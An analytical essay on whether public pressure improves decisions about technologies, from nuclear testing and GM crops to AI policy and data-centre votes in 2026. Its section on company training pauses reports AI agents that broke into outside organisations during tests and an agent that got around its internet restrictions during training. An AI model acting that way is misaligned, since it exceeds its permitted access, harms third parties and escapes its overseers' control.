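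Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev nevertheless agreed in 1987 to destroy all their medium-range land-based missiles. The historian Lawrence Wittner, in *Toward Nuclear Abolition* (2003), gives much of the credit to peace movements around the world. Paul Lettow, in *Ronald Reagan and His Quest to Abolish Nuclear Weapons* (2005), emphasises Reagan's long-standing hatred of the weapons. Both could be right, since a president who wants reductions can pursue them more easily when voters want them too. But if the freeze movement had won in 1982, it might have prevented this treaty, because the United States would not have deployed the new missiles it later traded for Soviet ones.

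### Nuclear power after two accidents

According to *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission*, American citizen groups opposed to nuclear power could not at first find a respectable scientific basis for their fear of a reactor accident. In the early 1970s, members of the Union of Concerned Scientists began to help them question officials at hearings. The hearings revealed that some of the Atomic Energy Commission's own experts doubted whether the emergency cooling systems would work, a real weakness that officials had played down. In 1974 Congress voted to split up the commission, which had been responsible for both promoting and regulating nuclear power.

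The effect of later public fear is more disputed. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted, but it released so little radiation that researchers have generally found no clear effect on health. The explosion at Chernobyl in 1986 killed about 30 workers and firefighters within months, and a UN-backed study estimated that up to 4,000 of the most exposed people might eventually die from the radiation. Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, and their government closed the country's reactors.

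The decline of nuclear power in the United States began before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 and only a handful a year from 1975 onwards. In *Collapse of an Industry* (1988), the sociologist John Campbell attributes the decline to rising costs and the way the industry and its regulation were organised. In *Nuclear Fear* (1988), the historian Spencer Weart traces hostility towards reactors to images of radiation and mad scientists that were older than the reactors. Fear may also have raised costs, since objections could delay construction while the utility paid interest on its loans.

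Abandoning nuclear power caused harm that voters couldn't easily see. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2022 that Germany's closure of reactors after the 2011 Fukushima accident caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mostly through air pollution from coal and other fossil fuel plants. At that rate, four years of closures would cause more deaths than the UN-backed estimate for Chernobyl. Germany could have avoided many of these deaths by closing coal plants first, and some people will accept a steady loss of life to avoid a small chance of disaster. But public discussion paid much less attention to the routine harm from fossil fuels than to nuclear accidents.

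### Genetically modified crops in Europe

In 1996 British ministers admitted that "mad cow disease" had probably spread to people, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe. Genetically modified (GM) soya began arriving from America the same year. It made weed control easier for farmers but had no obvious benefit for shoppers. By 1999 British supermarkets were removing GM ingredients from their products, and the European Union approved no new GM crops between 1998 and 2004.

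In the summer of 2003 the British government sponsored GM Nation?, a national debate about genetically modified (GM) crops. *On evaluating the GM Nation?* (Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues, 2006) recounts that the government promised to consider the public's views along with its experts' advice before deciding whether to allow the crops to be grown commercially. Friends of the Earth, which campaigned against GM crops, said the result showed that the public didn't want them, according to GMWatch's *Most Britons oppose GM crops* (2003).

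The debate had attracted more than 36,000 completed questionnaires from people who had chosen to fill them in. Pidgeon, Poortinga and colleagues (2005), in *Using surveys in public participation processes for risk decision-making*, compared these with a survey of a representative sample of 1,363 people. They found that the questionnaires did not fully represent public opinion, which was fragmented and often ambivalent. More questionnaires from the same sort of volunteers would not have made the results more representative. In the survey, 36% opposed GM food and crops, 13% supported them and 39% were undecided. Ipsos' *GM Food* reports that 85% of the sample thought too little was known about long-term effects on health, yet 56% thought GM crops could benefit people in developing countries.

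The organisers had also held closed discussion groups with people who were not activists, to check whether the open meetings were typical. Critics disputed that the groups could do this, and the organisers later put less weight on this check, according to the Open University. Horlick-Jones and colleagues still thought the debate had produced widespread interest and considered discussion.

In March 2004 the British government approved one variety of GM maize, with conditions. Farm trials had found more wildlife in fields of this maize than in fields of conventional maize, but less in fields of GM beet and oilseed rape than in fields of the conventional crops. The manufacturer, Bayer, withdrew the maize within weeks because it thought the conditions made the crop uneconomic. As a result, British farmers grew no GM crops commercially, although most of the public had not clearly opposed them.

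European fears that GM food is unsafe to eat now look exaggerated. A 2016 review by the US National Academies found no evidence that GM foods on the market were riskier than other foods. But many opponents also disliked giving a few companies more control over farming, and evidence about food safety can't settle that objection. Europeans could reject the crops without losing much. The political scientist Robert Paarlberg argued in *Starved for Science* (2008) that European attitudes also discouraged African governments from allowing crops that would have helped poor farmers. If he is right, much of the harm fell on people who had no vote in Europe.

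### Scientists at Asilomar, citizens in Cambridge

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared that a modified microbe might escape and spread disease or cancer. Scientists voluntarily suspended the experiments that worried them most, and in February 1975 about 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar in California to agree on how to resume.

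*Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes a hurried but productive meeting. Within four days the scientists had agreed that most experiments could go ahead with safeguards matched to the estimated danger. Only four or five people voted against the final statement. The next day an advisory committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, adopted the statement as interim rules.

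The Asilomar meeting was quick partly because it left so many people out. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, said in an open letter that such decisions must not be made without the public. Participants received copies but never formally discussed it. *Trust in Science* quotes Paul Berg, who chaired the meeting, as later writing that scientists had "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology". The scientists also concentrated on accidents. Cobb (2025) notes in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* that Matthew Meselson, a biologist and campaigner against biological weapons, was absent and could have helped them think about deliberate misuse.

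The public debate that Berg had feared began in Cambridge, Massachusetts, the following year. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes how a newspaper story about a planned Harvard laboratory reached the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had fought the university throughout his career. He held hearings in a crowded city hall and warned that a microbe could be as destructive as a monster. In July 1976 the city council voted five to four to suspend the riskier experiments for three months, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*.

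The Cambridge council also appointed a review board of local residents, none of whom had done biological research. They included a physician, a clerk and a nun who worked as a nurse. Cambridge Day reports that the board ran itself like a jury and heard both sides. Its members listened to 75 hours of testimony and deliberated for another 25, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. They unanimously recommended letting the research continue under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's, and in February 1977 every councillor, including Vellucci, voted for nearly all of their proposals. The new law banned the most dangerous class of experiments and set up a city committee to oversee the rest.

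Supporters of citizen panels can point out that people with no training studied a frightening technical subject and reached a moderate conclusion. A sceptic could answer that they simply believed the more impressive witnesses. Cambridge Day says that the scientists in favour had a more polished argument and better data, so either explanation is possible. The board didn't correct every omission by the experts. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who worked on recombinant DNA at the time, told The Harvard Crimson that the debate had ignored bioterrorism.

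The rules also caused problems for scientists. Harvard's had to borrow space elsewhere until its new laboratory was finished, and David Baltimore of MIT complained that the city forbade experiments that the NIH allowed. Over the next few years, however, biotechnology companies came to see the rules as an advantage. In 1980 Biogen chose Cambridge, despite its strict rules, partly because the political fight there was over and neighbouring cities were unpredictable. Another firm, the Genetics Institute, tried to open a laboratory in Somerville, which had no rules. About 200 residents came to a meeting about it, and an alderman asked how they should feel about something that had frightened scientists five years earlier. The firm gave up on the site and eventually moved to Cambridge.

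Feldman and Lowe (2008) argue in *Consensus from Controversy* that the Cambridge law helped anchor the biotechnology industry there. The law probably explains why firms preferred Cambridge to Somerville better than it explains why they came to Massachusetts at all, since Biogen also wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, and biotechnology grew quickly around San Francisco under looser rules. Still, about 90 Boston-area communities had passed similar regulations by 2024, and Scheffler says the industry encouraged many of them.

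The feared epidemics never happened, but the decisions at Asilomar and in Cambridge both look reasonable by the evidence of the time. Fredrickson rejects judging Asilomar by the outcome, because nobody knew in 1975 how the experiments would turn out. Cambridge took much longer than Asilomar to produce rules, but its residents had more reason to accept them. According to the Cambridge Public Health Department's *Municipal Biosafety Oversight* (2023), recent disputes over laboratories in Cambridge have been about nuisances and housing, while people in outlying towns still argue about biological danger. The department is praising its own system, but the contrast is consistent with what happened to the Genetics Institute.

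### Fourteen days

Britain combined experts and lay people differently when it had to decide about research on human embryos. The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) was born in 1978, and in 1982 the government appointed a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock. Of the other members, seven were doctors and scientists who did not work directly on IVF, and eight came from other professions, including social work, law and theology, according to the Baker Institute's *The Warnock Report and International Human Embryo Research Policies* (2019).

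In 1984 the Warnock committee recommended a 14-day limit on keeping human embryos alive in the laboratory. Franklin (2019), in *Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report*, explains that the committee based this limit on the primitive streak, a structure that forms in the embryo at about that time. Before the streak forms, an embryo can still split into twins and has no nervous system, so it cannot suffer. These facts gave people who disagreed about the moral importance of embryos a definite place to compromise, though they don't prove that a 13-day-old embryo has none. According to the Progress Educational Trust's *The 14 Day Rule and Human Embryo Research*, Warnock thought that public acceptance of a technology depended on how people felt about it as well as on what they knew.

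In 1985 a bill that would have stopped embryo research won an early vote in the House of Commons by 238 to 66, but ran out of parliamentary time. Scientists and patients spent several years explaining the research to politicians and the public, and in 1990 the Commons voted by 364 to 193 to allow it. Supporters see this as an example of the public learning about a technology before deciding. Opponents can reply that it was successful lobbying, helped by the new term "pre-embryo", which made the embryo sound less human.

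An American government report had proposed the same limit in 1979, but it did not lead to a law. Britain made the limit part of the criminal law in 1990 and created a new authority to license research. The limit also restricted scientists very little, since for more than 30 years nobody could keep an embryo alive long enough to reach it. When researchers kept embryos alive for 13 days in 2016, some wanted a longer limit. According to the Progress Educational Trust, Warnock thought it was too soon, partly because the public needed more time to understand the science.

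### Comparing the cases

The table leaves out the atomic bomb because the public could not press for anything. The entries are rough judgements, and a historian could reasonably disagree with several of them.

| Case | Could people see or measure the harm? | Was the remedy cheap? | Was there a trusted way to carry it out or check it? | How the result looks now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests in the atmosphere | Yes | Yes, tests could move underground | Yes, each side could detect the other's tests | Good for health |
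| CFCs in aerosols | Not at first | Yes | Yes | Good |
| Nuclear freeze | No | No | No | Disputed |
| Nuclear power | After accidents | No | Often not | Disputed |
| GM crops in Europe | No | Yes, for Europeans | No | Disputed |
| Recombinant DNA in Cambridge | No | Mostly | Yes | Good |
| Embryo research in Britain | No | Yes, for 30 years | Yes | Mostly good |

These cases are famous because something dramatic happened, so they are a poor sample. Few people write histories of technologies that the public ignored and officials handled well, or of campaigns that failed before anyone noticed them. Nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, either. Kennedy might have obtained the same test ban treaty without the baby tooth survey, and Germans might have burned just as much coal if they had never feared nuclear reactors.

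With only seven cases, it is also easy to find a meaningless pattern. If a historian checked 20 irrelevant yes-or-no features, each assigned to the cases as if by coin toss, the chance that at least one would perfectly separate the good results from the disputed ones would be about 27%.

With those warnings, the table suggests the hypothesis that public pressure tends to improve decisions when the remedy requires little sacrifice and people trust whoever carries it out or checks it. Visible harm seems to matter less. It helped to end atmospheric testing, but Cambridge and Britain made sensible rules without it, and the visible harm at Chernobyl led some countries to choices that may have caused more deaths than they prevented.

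A less flattering explanation is that public pressure succeeds mainly when it demands little. The superpowers could still test nuclear weapons underground, aerosol companies had other propellants, and embryologists agreed not to do experiments that weren't yet possible. The US Clean Air Act of 1970 is a counterexample, because it followed intense public pressure and forced carmakers and other industries to make expensive changes. Later government studies found that its benefits far exceeded its costs. A new federal agency had the power to enforce the law, so trusted enforcement may matter more than an easy remedy.

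## What public concern about AI has changed in elections, laws and company conduct

In 2026 Americans had unusually direct chances to act on their worries about AI. They elected a new Congress in November, and in dozens of towns and counties they also voted on whether to restrict data centres, the large buildings full of computers that train and run AI systems. State legislators, the White House and AI companies made decisions about safety around the same time. Most of these decisions are too recent to judge by their results, but we can already examine how many came from public concern and whether they addressed it.

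### What people say when pollsters mention AI, and when they don't

In a poll by AP and the research centre NORC before the midterm elections, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too quickly, 27% said the speed was about right and 8% said it was too slow. Few want to stop AI altogether. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), people would rather slow it down, partly because they expect it to help with medical discoveries. Most also think the United States must develop AI faster than China.

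Poll answers about human extinction depend heavily on how the question is worded. In October, Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* reported that 62% of registered voters thought AI could get out of control and put the future of humankind at risk. A Politico poll, described in The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), asked people to rate the risk on a scale, and ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports how many thought the risk was high. The Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise awareness of such risks, asked 300 Americans to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. Its question didn't mention AI, and it counted answers such as "robots" as AI.

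| Poll | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The Blaze, on Politico's poll | The risk that AI destroys humanity is at least moderate | 63% |
| Reuters | AI could get out of control and risk humankind's future | 62% |
| The Blaze, on Politico's poll | The risk that AI destroys humanity is significant or almost a certainty | 37% |
| ABC News | There is a high risk of human extinction from AI | 33% |
| Existential Risk Observatory | AI is among the three likeliest causes of extinction (unprompted) | 24% |

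Someone who agrees that AI "could" endanger humanity may think the chance is tiny, and may never have considered it before the pollster asked. The unprompted figure is a better guide to how many people have the danger in mind, though the Existential Risk Observatory admits it is rough. Some respondents answered carelessly, and people who take paid online surveys may come across AI more than most. With 300 respondents, the margin of error is about five percentage points. Still, the same question produced 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023 and 15% in April 2024, and chance alone would rarely produce a rise from 15% to 24%.

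The prompted answers have been much steadier. The 62% in the Reuters poll was about the same as in August 2025, although OpenAI's agents had since escaped from a test and hacked another company, and an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a warning that AI could wipe out humanity. People had noticed at least some of this. In a September Reuters poll, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 69% said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Perhaps most people who were open to the idea of a catastrophe had already accepted it by 2025, and the events of 2026 gave them more reason to think about it.

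Other dangers worried people more than extinction did. In the ABC poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and 65% a high risk of it eliminating many jobs. In the October Reuters poll, 84% of voters considered AI a threat to American workers, more than said the same of illegal immigration or competition from foreign workers.

None of these polls tested whether people understood the dangers. A truck driver in Minnesota told AP that he feared losing his job to self-driving trucks, and explained the larger danger by recalling the film *Terminator*.

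### What people would choose

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) studied which kinds of regulation people prefer when they have to choose. In December 2025 they showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing and in war. The proposals varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. The researchers compared people's choices to estimate how much each feature mattered.

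Proposals that put safety first were 12 percentage points more likely to win than those that put innovation first, roughly 56% to 44%. The preferences for government control and for international rules were only about a quarter as strong, and neither American nor Chinese respondents preferred international rules. In China, even the preference for safety was too small to distinguish from chance. The overall preference for safety was clear but not overwhelming, and respondents did not have to give up anything real to express it.

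People who knew more about AI were more likely to support regulating it. This gives some encouragement to those who want to educate the public, but it doesn't show that learning about AI changed anyone's mind. Respondents with high incomes, a good education and professional or managerial jobs put less weight on safety than others. Officials and executives mostly come from that group, which may be one reason why American policy, which emphasizes innovation and self-regulation, matches Americans' preferences so poorly.

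Lundgren and Tallberg found that being on the left or the right made no difference to these preferences. An earlier survey of 24,493 people in 11 countries, described in Social Europe (2026), found that ideology was the strongest personal predictor of how strictly people wanted to regulate AI that replaces workers. The results may differ because the left and right have long disagreed about protecting jobs, whereas AI safety is a new issue.

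AI may be becoming a partisan issue in the United States. In the AP poll, about three quarters of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. In the ABC poll, 80% of Republicans who identified with Donald Trump's MAGA movement approved of his handling of AI, but only 49% of other Republicans did. People seem to be judging AI policy partly by what they think of the president. The issue was still not very partisan by the autumn, though, since about half of Americans trusted neither party to handle AI.

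### Did AI decide any elections?

The Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November and will hold at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports an NBC exit poll in which 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor.

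The Cato Institute (2026), which favours light regulation, cites polls that suggest AI mattered much less to voters. In an October survey by the *New York Times* and Siena, less than 1% of the electorate named AI and data centres as the most important issue in their vote. Gallup found that voters ranked them tenth out of eleven issues, ahead of only climate change. These results are compatible with the exit poll, because voters can call several issues a major factor when asked about each one separately. But the polls Cato cites suggest that most voters would not have given up much on prices or the economy to get a better AI policy.

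A minor issue can decide close races. If 2% of voters switch from one party to the other, the margin changes by four points, and the cause would be hard to detect in an exit poll. The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) offers some evidence that this happened. In an August survey of 1,000 adults, opponents of data centres were more likely to favour Democratic candidates, even after the researchers adjusted for party, ideology and demographics. However, some voters may have turned against data centres because a Democrat they already liked was campaigning against them.

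Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by publication were "boosters" of AI, according to its own ratings. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the Republicans who kept their seats were also boosters. If 85% of all House Republicans were boosters, we would expect about 13 of the 15 to be boosters even if AI had no effect on who lost. Trump was unpopular and people were worried about the cost of living, so many of the 15 would probably have lost whatever their views on AI.

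### Money for and against regulation

Two networks of super PACs, political funds that can spend unlimited amounts but may not coordinate with candidates, fought over AI policy. Leading the Future, whose donors include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Public First, with money from Anthropic, wants stricter rules. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that 41 of the 48 candidates Leading the Future backed won seats in Congress, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. Those rates are weak evidence of what voters thought of either cause, since many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats.

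The industry did badly in competitive races. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side backed by AI or cryptocurrency super PACs lost nine of the twelve such races that had a result by the next morning. This count combines two industries, and most Republicans in close races lost that night with or without such money. In the AI industry's most expensive loss of the general election, groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and beat her in a state that Trump had won by 18 points.

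The largest fight was a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written New York's AI safety law, while Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, and the industry's spending may have discouraged other legislators from writing such laws. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

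Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who also wrote state AI laws, won seats with Public First's help. Rutinel took a closely contested district from a Republican. Large majorities of both parties there had told pollsters that they wanted the government to test new AI programs before release, so his win may be the best example of concern about AI's safety helping to elect someone who shared it, but nobody knows how many people voted for him for that reason.

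### The vote against data centres

Voters' views were much clearer where data centres were on the ballot. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* counted 33 local restrictions passed by the next morning. WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* gives a later count of 47 measures, in which voters had sided against data centres in 44 and for them in one, with two results still to come. The Cato Institute points out that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio and that they ranged from bans to zoning reviews. The group Conserve Ohio helped many of the towns write theirs, so the results are partly evidence of good organising in one state.

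Few of the Ohio votes were close. WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) reports that the town of Trenton banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts with 80% of the vote, and the village of Perry passed its measure with 87%. Perry's measure allows data centres but requires developers who want tax incentives to put up money that they lose if they break their promises about jobs and tax revenue. Voters in Piqua removed three city commissioners who had approved a data centre for Meta.

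This is the clearest case in 2026 of the public getting what it voted for. A data centre needs land and a permit, and local governments control both, so residents could vote on a specific proposal and a zoning office could enforce the result. Public pressure also tended to work in earlier technology disputes when someone people trusted could carry out a fairly cheap remedy. But the measures came too late for some residents, because projects that already have permits will mostly go ahead. Conserve Ohio now wants a statewide ban on large data centres. By mid-November it had about 150,000 of the roughly 459,000 signatures needed to put a constitutional amendment on the 2027 ballot, according to WVXU's *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers* (2026).

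### A nuisance next door or a brake on AI?

People who worry about AI may have voted against data centres because they could not vote on AI itself. They may also have done so because of noise and higher electricity bills, which would have led them to vote against aluminium smelters too.

The best evidence for the second explanation is the reasons people give in their own words. In the August survey described by The Conversation, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of electricity or water. Only 13% expressed a general distrust of AI or its industry. One of the organisers in Upper Sandusky, Ohio, said she didn't oppose AI at all. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* also treats fear of AI and opposition to data centres as separate kinds of hostility.

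On the other hand, CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found in exit polls that voters who thought AI did more harm than good opposed having a data centre nearby, while those who thought it would help society were more open to one. Nazzaro and Frazin describe data centres as one of the few tangible signs of AI, and quote a campaigner who thinks they stand for people's fear of losing their jobs. Someone who is afraid of AI may object to a data centre's water use because a zoning board will listen to that. The causation could also run the other way, with people who are angry about their bills coming to dislike AI.

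Infrastructure for America, an industry group, responded to the votes with a voluntary pledge not to put extra strain on local power and water supplies. If developers keep this promise and opposition collapses, most people probably objected to the nuisance, but if voters go on rejecting quiet data centres that pay for their own electricity, they must object to something else.

People's votes could slow AI down, whatever their motives. International Business Times' *AI Industry Faces Reckoning as Democrats Win Congress* reports that Goldman Sachs expected temporary bans, which might affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data centre capacity. Texas, where much of that growth was planned, elected a governor who wants such a ban. For someone who thinks safety research needs more time, a slowdown may be the election's most useful result.

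Blocking data centres is an unreliable way to make AI safer, though. A company that has to wait an extra year for its next data centre might train its next model a year later, or it might train the model on time by using computers it had set aside for customers and running fewer safety tests. A ban does not control which it does. Companies can also build elsewhere, and the Cato Institute notes that Google has announced a $15 billion expansion in Malaysia. A voter who supported a ban for fear of losing control of AI would have helped to delay some data centres, but the ban would not provide inspectors to check AI systems.

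### State laws that came before the backlash

The public mood of 2026 had less influence on the main state laws on AI safety, because two of them are older. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a safety bill by Scott Wiener after large technology companies opposed it. In September 2025 he signed a narrower bill, also by Wiener, which requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, that December, and Illinois followed in 2026.

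Public concern can't easily explain why Newsom vetoed one bill and signed the other. The survey in Social Europe began in spring 2024, before the veto, and found that majorities in every country it covered, including the United States, supported an independent authority to regulate AI. The bill, however, had changed by 2025. The first version would have exposed developers to lawsuits over catastrophic harm, while the second mostly required them to provide information, and Anthropic endorsed it. The persistence of a few legislators seems to explain why California has a law, and lobbying explains much of its content. Public support probably helped by making it risky for politicians to oppose every version.

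Illinois legislators could copy two existing laws, so they needed less pressure to act, and it is unclear whether growing concern hurried them. Newsom's actions are stronger evidence that recent events had an effect. He had vetoed the first bill, but in 2026 he told state agencies to work on new safety proposals, including a possible "kill switch" for the most capable models. The attack on Hugging Face, the warnings from AI companies' employees and the coming election might each have been enough to prompt him.

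### An accord without penalties

At the end of September, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed with Trump on voluntary safety principles. They promised, among other things, to work with independent auditors, but the agreement includes no consequences for a company that doesn't. Trump had dismissed warnings about AI as a "hoax", and had rejected new guardrails earlier that month.

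Public concern is a plausible reason for his change of approach, since the election was five weeks away and two thirds of Americans disapproved of how he was handling AI. The summer's incidents and company leaders' calls for a slowdown also made it harder to do nothing. Those leaders had little reason to refuse a voluntary promise. The companies' interests explain the lack of penalties better than voters' wishes do, because 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans in the October Reuters poll wanted stricter government regulation.

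If the accord was meant to reassure voters, it didn't work very well. Reuters began that poll the day after the signing, and 57% of voters still said the administration wasn't taking AI's risks seriously enough or at all. In the ABC poll two weeks later, two thirds of Americans, including 54% of Republicans, thought the federal government was doing too little to regulate AI. Voters who reward visible action don't necessarily reward the signing of an accord, though some of those polled may not have heard of it.

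### Why companies paused training

The companies' most expensive safety decisions of 2026 followed incidents during testing. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. After disclosing that its own models had broken into three organisations during tests, Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities. It also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

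In September an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then announced a wider pause in training, testing and using its most capable models with tools. It also shelved a model planned for release in October because, Reuters reported, the model did not reliably stay within the limits set for it.

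OpenAI stopped the September training run before the public heard about the problem. Engineers who find that an agent is escaping from its test environment have good reasons to stop it, including the danger to their own systems, even if no voter ever learns of it. Public fear of a catastrophe was no higher in October 2026 than in August 2025, before any of these pauses, so an incident explains their timing much better than public fear does.

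Publicity may still have affected how long the pauses lasted and how openly the companies described them. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack before OpenAI had worked out that its own agents were probably responsible, so OpenAI could hardly have kept quiet. By September, over a thousand employees across the industry had signed "Pacing the Frontier", and a company that resumed training too early also had to expect questions from Congress, journalists and its own staff. But the companies decided for themselves when it was safe to resume, so nobody outside could check whether they had waited long enough.

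### Since the election

News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reports that before the election, the only AI measure Congress could plausibly have passed was a fairly weak one about electricity costs. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that six days after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on energy permits that would protect households from paying for data centres' electricity. The bill still needs a final vote. It addresses the complaint that voters made most visibly, but not the risk of losing control of AI.

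Safety laws will be harder to pass. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so the Democrats will need at least four Republicans. If Trump vetoes a bill and every member votes, they will need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives to override him. The 73 senators who advanced the energy bill would have been enough to override a veto in the Senate, but no safety bill has yet had that much support.

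Still, the election has changed what Congress is likely to do about AI safety. According to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*, Congress is now far less likely to override state AI laws. Overriding them had been one of Leading the Future's main aims. Democratic committee leaders in the House have asked five AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. From January they will also be able to demand documents and testimony, and a president can't veto a hearing. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new caucus on AI safety and innovation.

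Lau and colleagues report that Lori Trahan, a Democratic representative, is rewriting a bipartisan safety bill called the FRONTIER Act. Her new version would let states keep stricter laws and would require audits when companies use AI systems to help build new ones. Her Republican co-author hasn't agreed to the changes. Trahan may go ahead without him, which might give the Democrats a better bill but would make it harder to win the Republican votes they need. Some incoming committee leaders are trying to block a special House committee on AI because it would take work away from their own committees.

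Other AI laws may pass for reasons that have little to do with public fear of AI. At the end of November, the one most likely to pass was a set of limits on selling advanced chips to China. House leaders of both parties supported the limits after a scandal involving the chipmaker Nvidia, and rivalry with China would have given them a reason to do so even if most voters had never heard of AI.

The companies have treated the election mainly as a public relations problem. International Business Times reports that OpenAI plans to call data centres "AI compute campuses", while Meta is hiring people to improve its relations with Democrats. Anthropic has offered lawmakers a draft safety bill. According to the Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, the draft defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more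 than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage. Few of the people who voted against data centres will read that definition, but if Congress adopts it, it could determine when the government may intervene.
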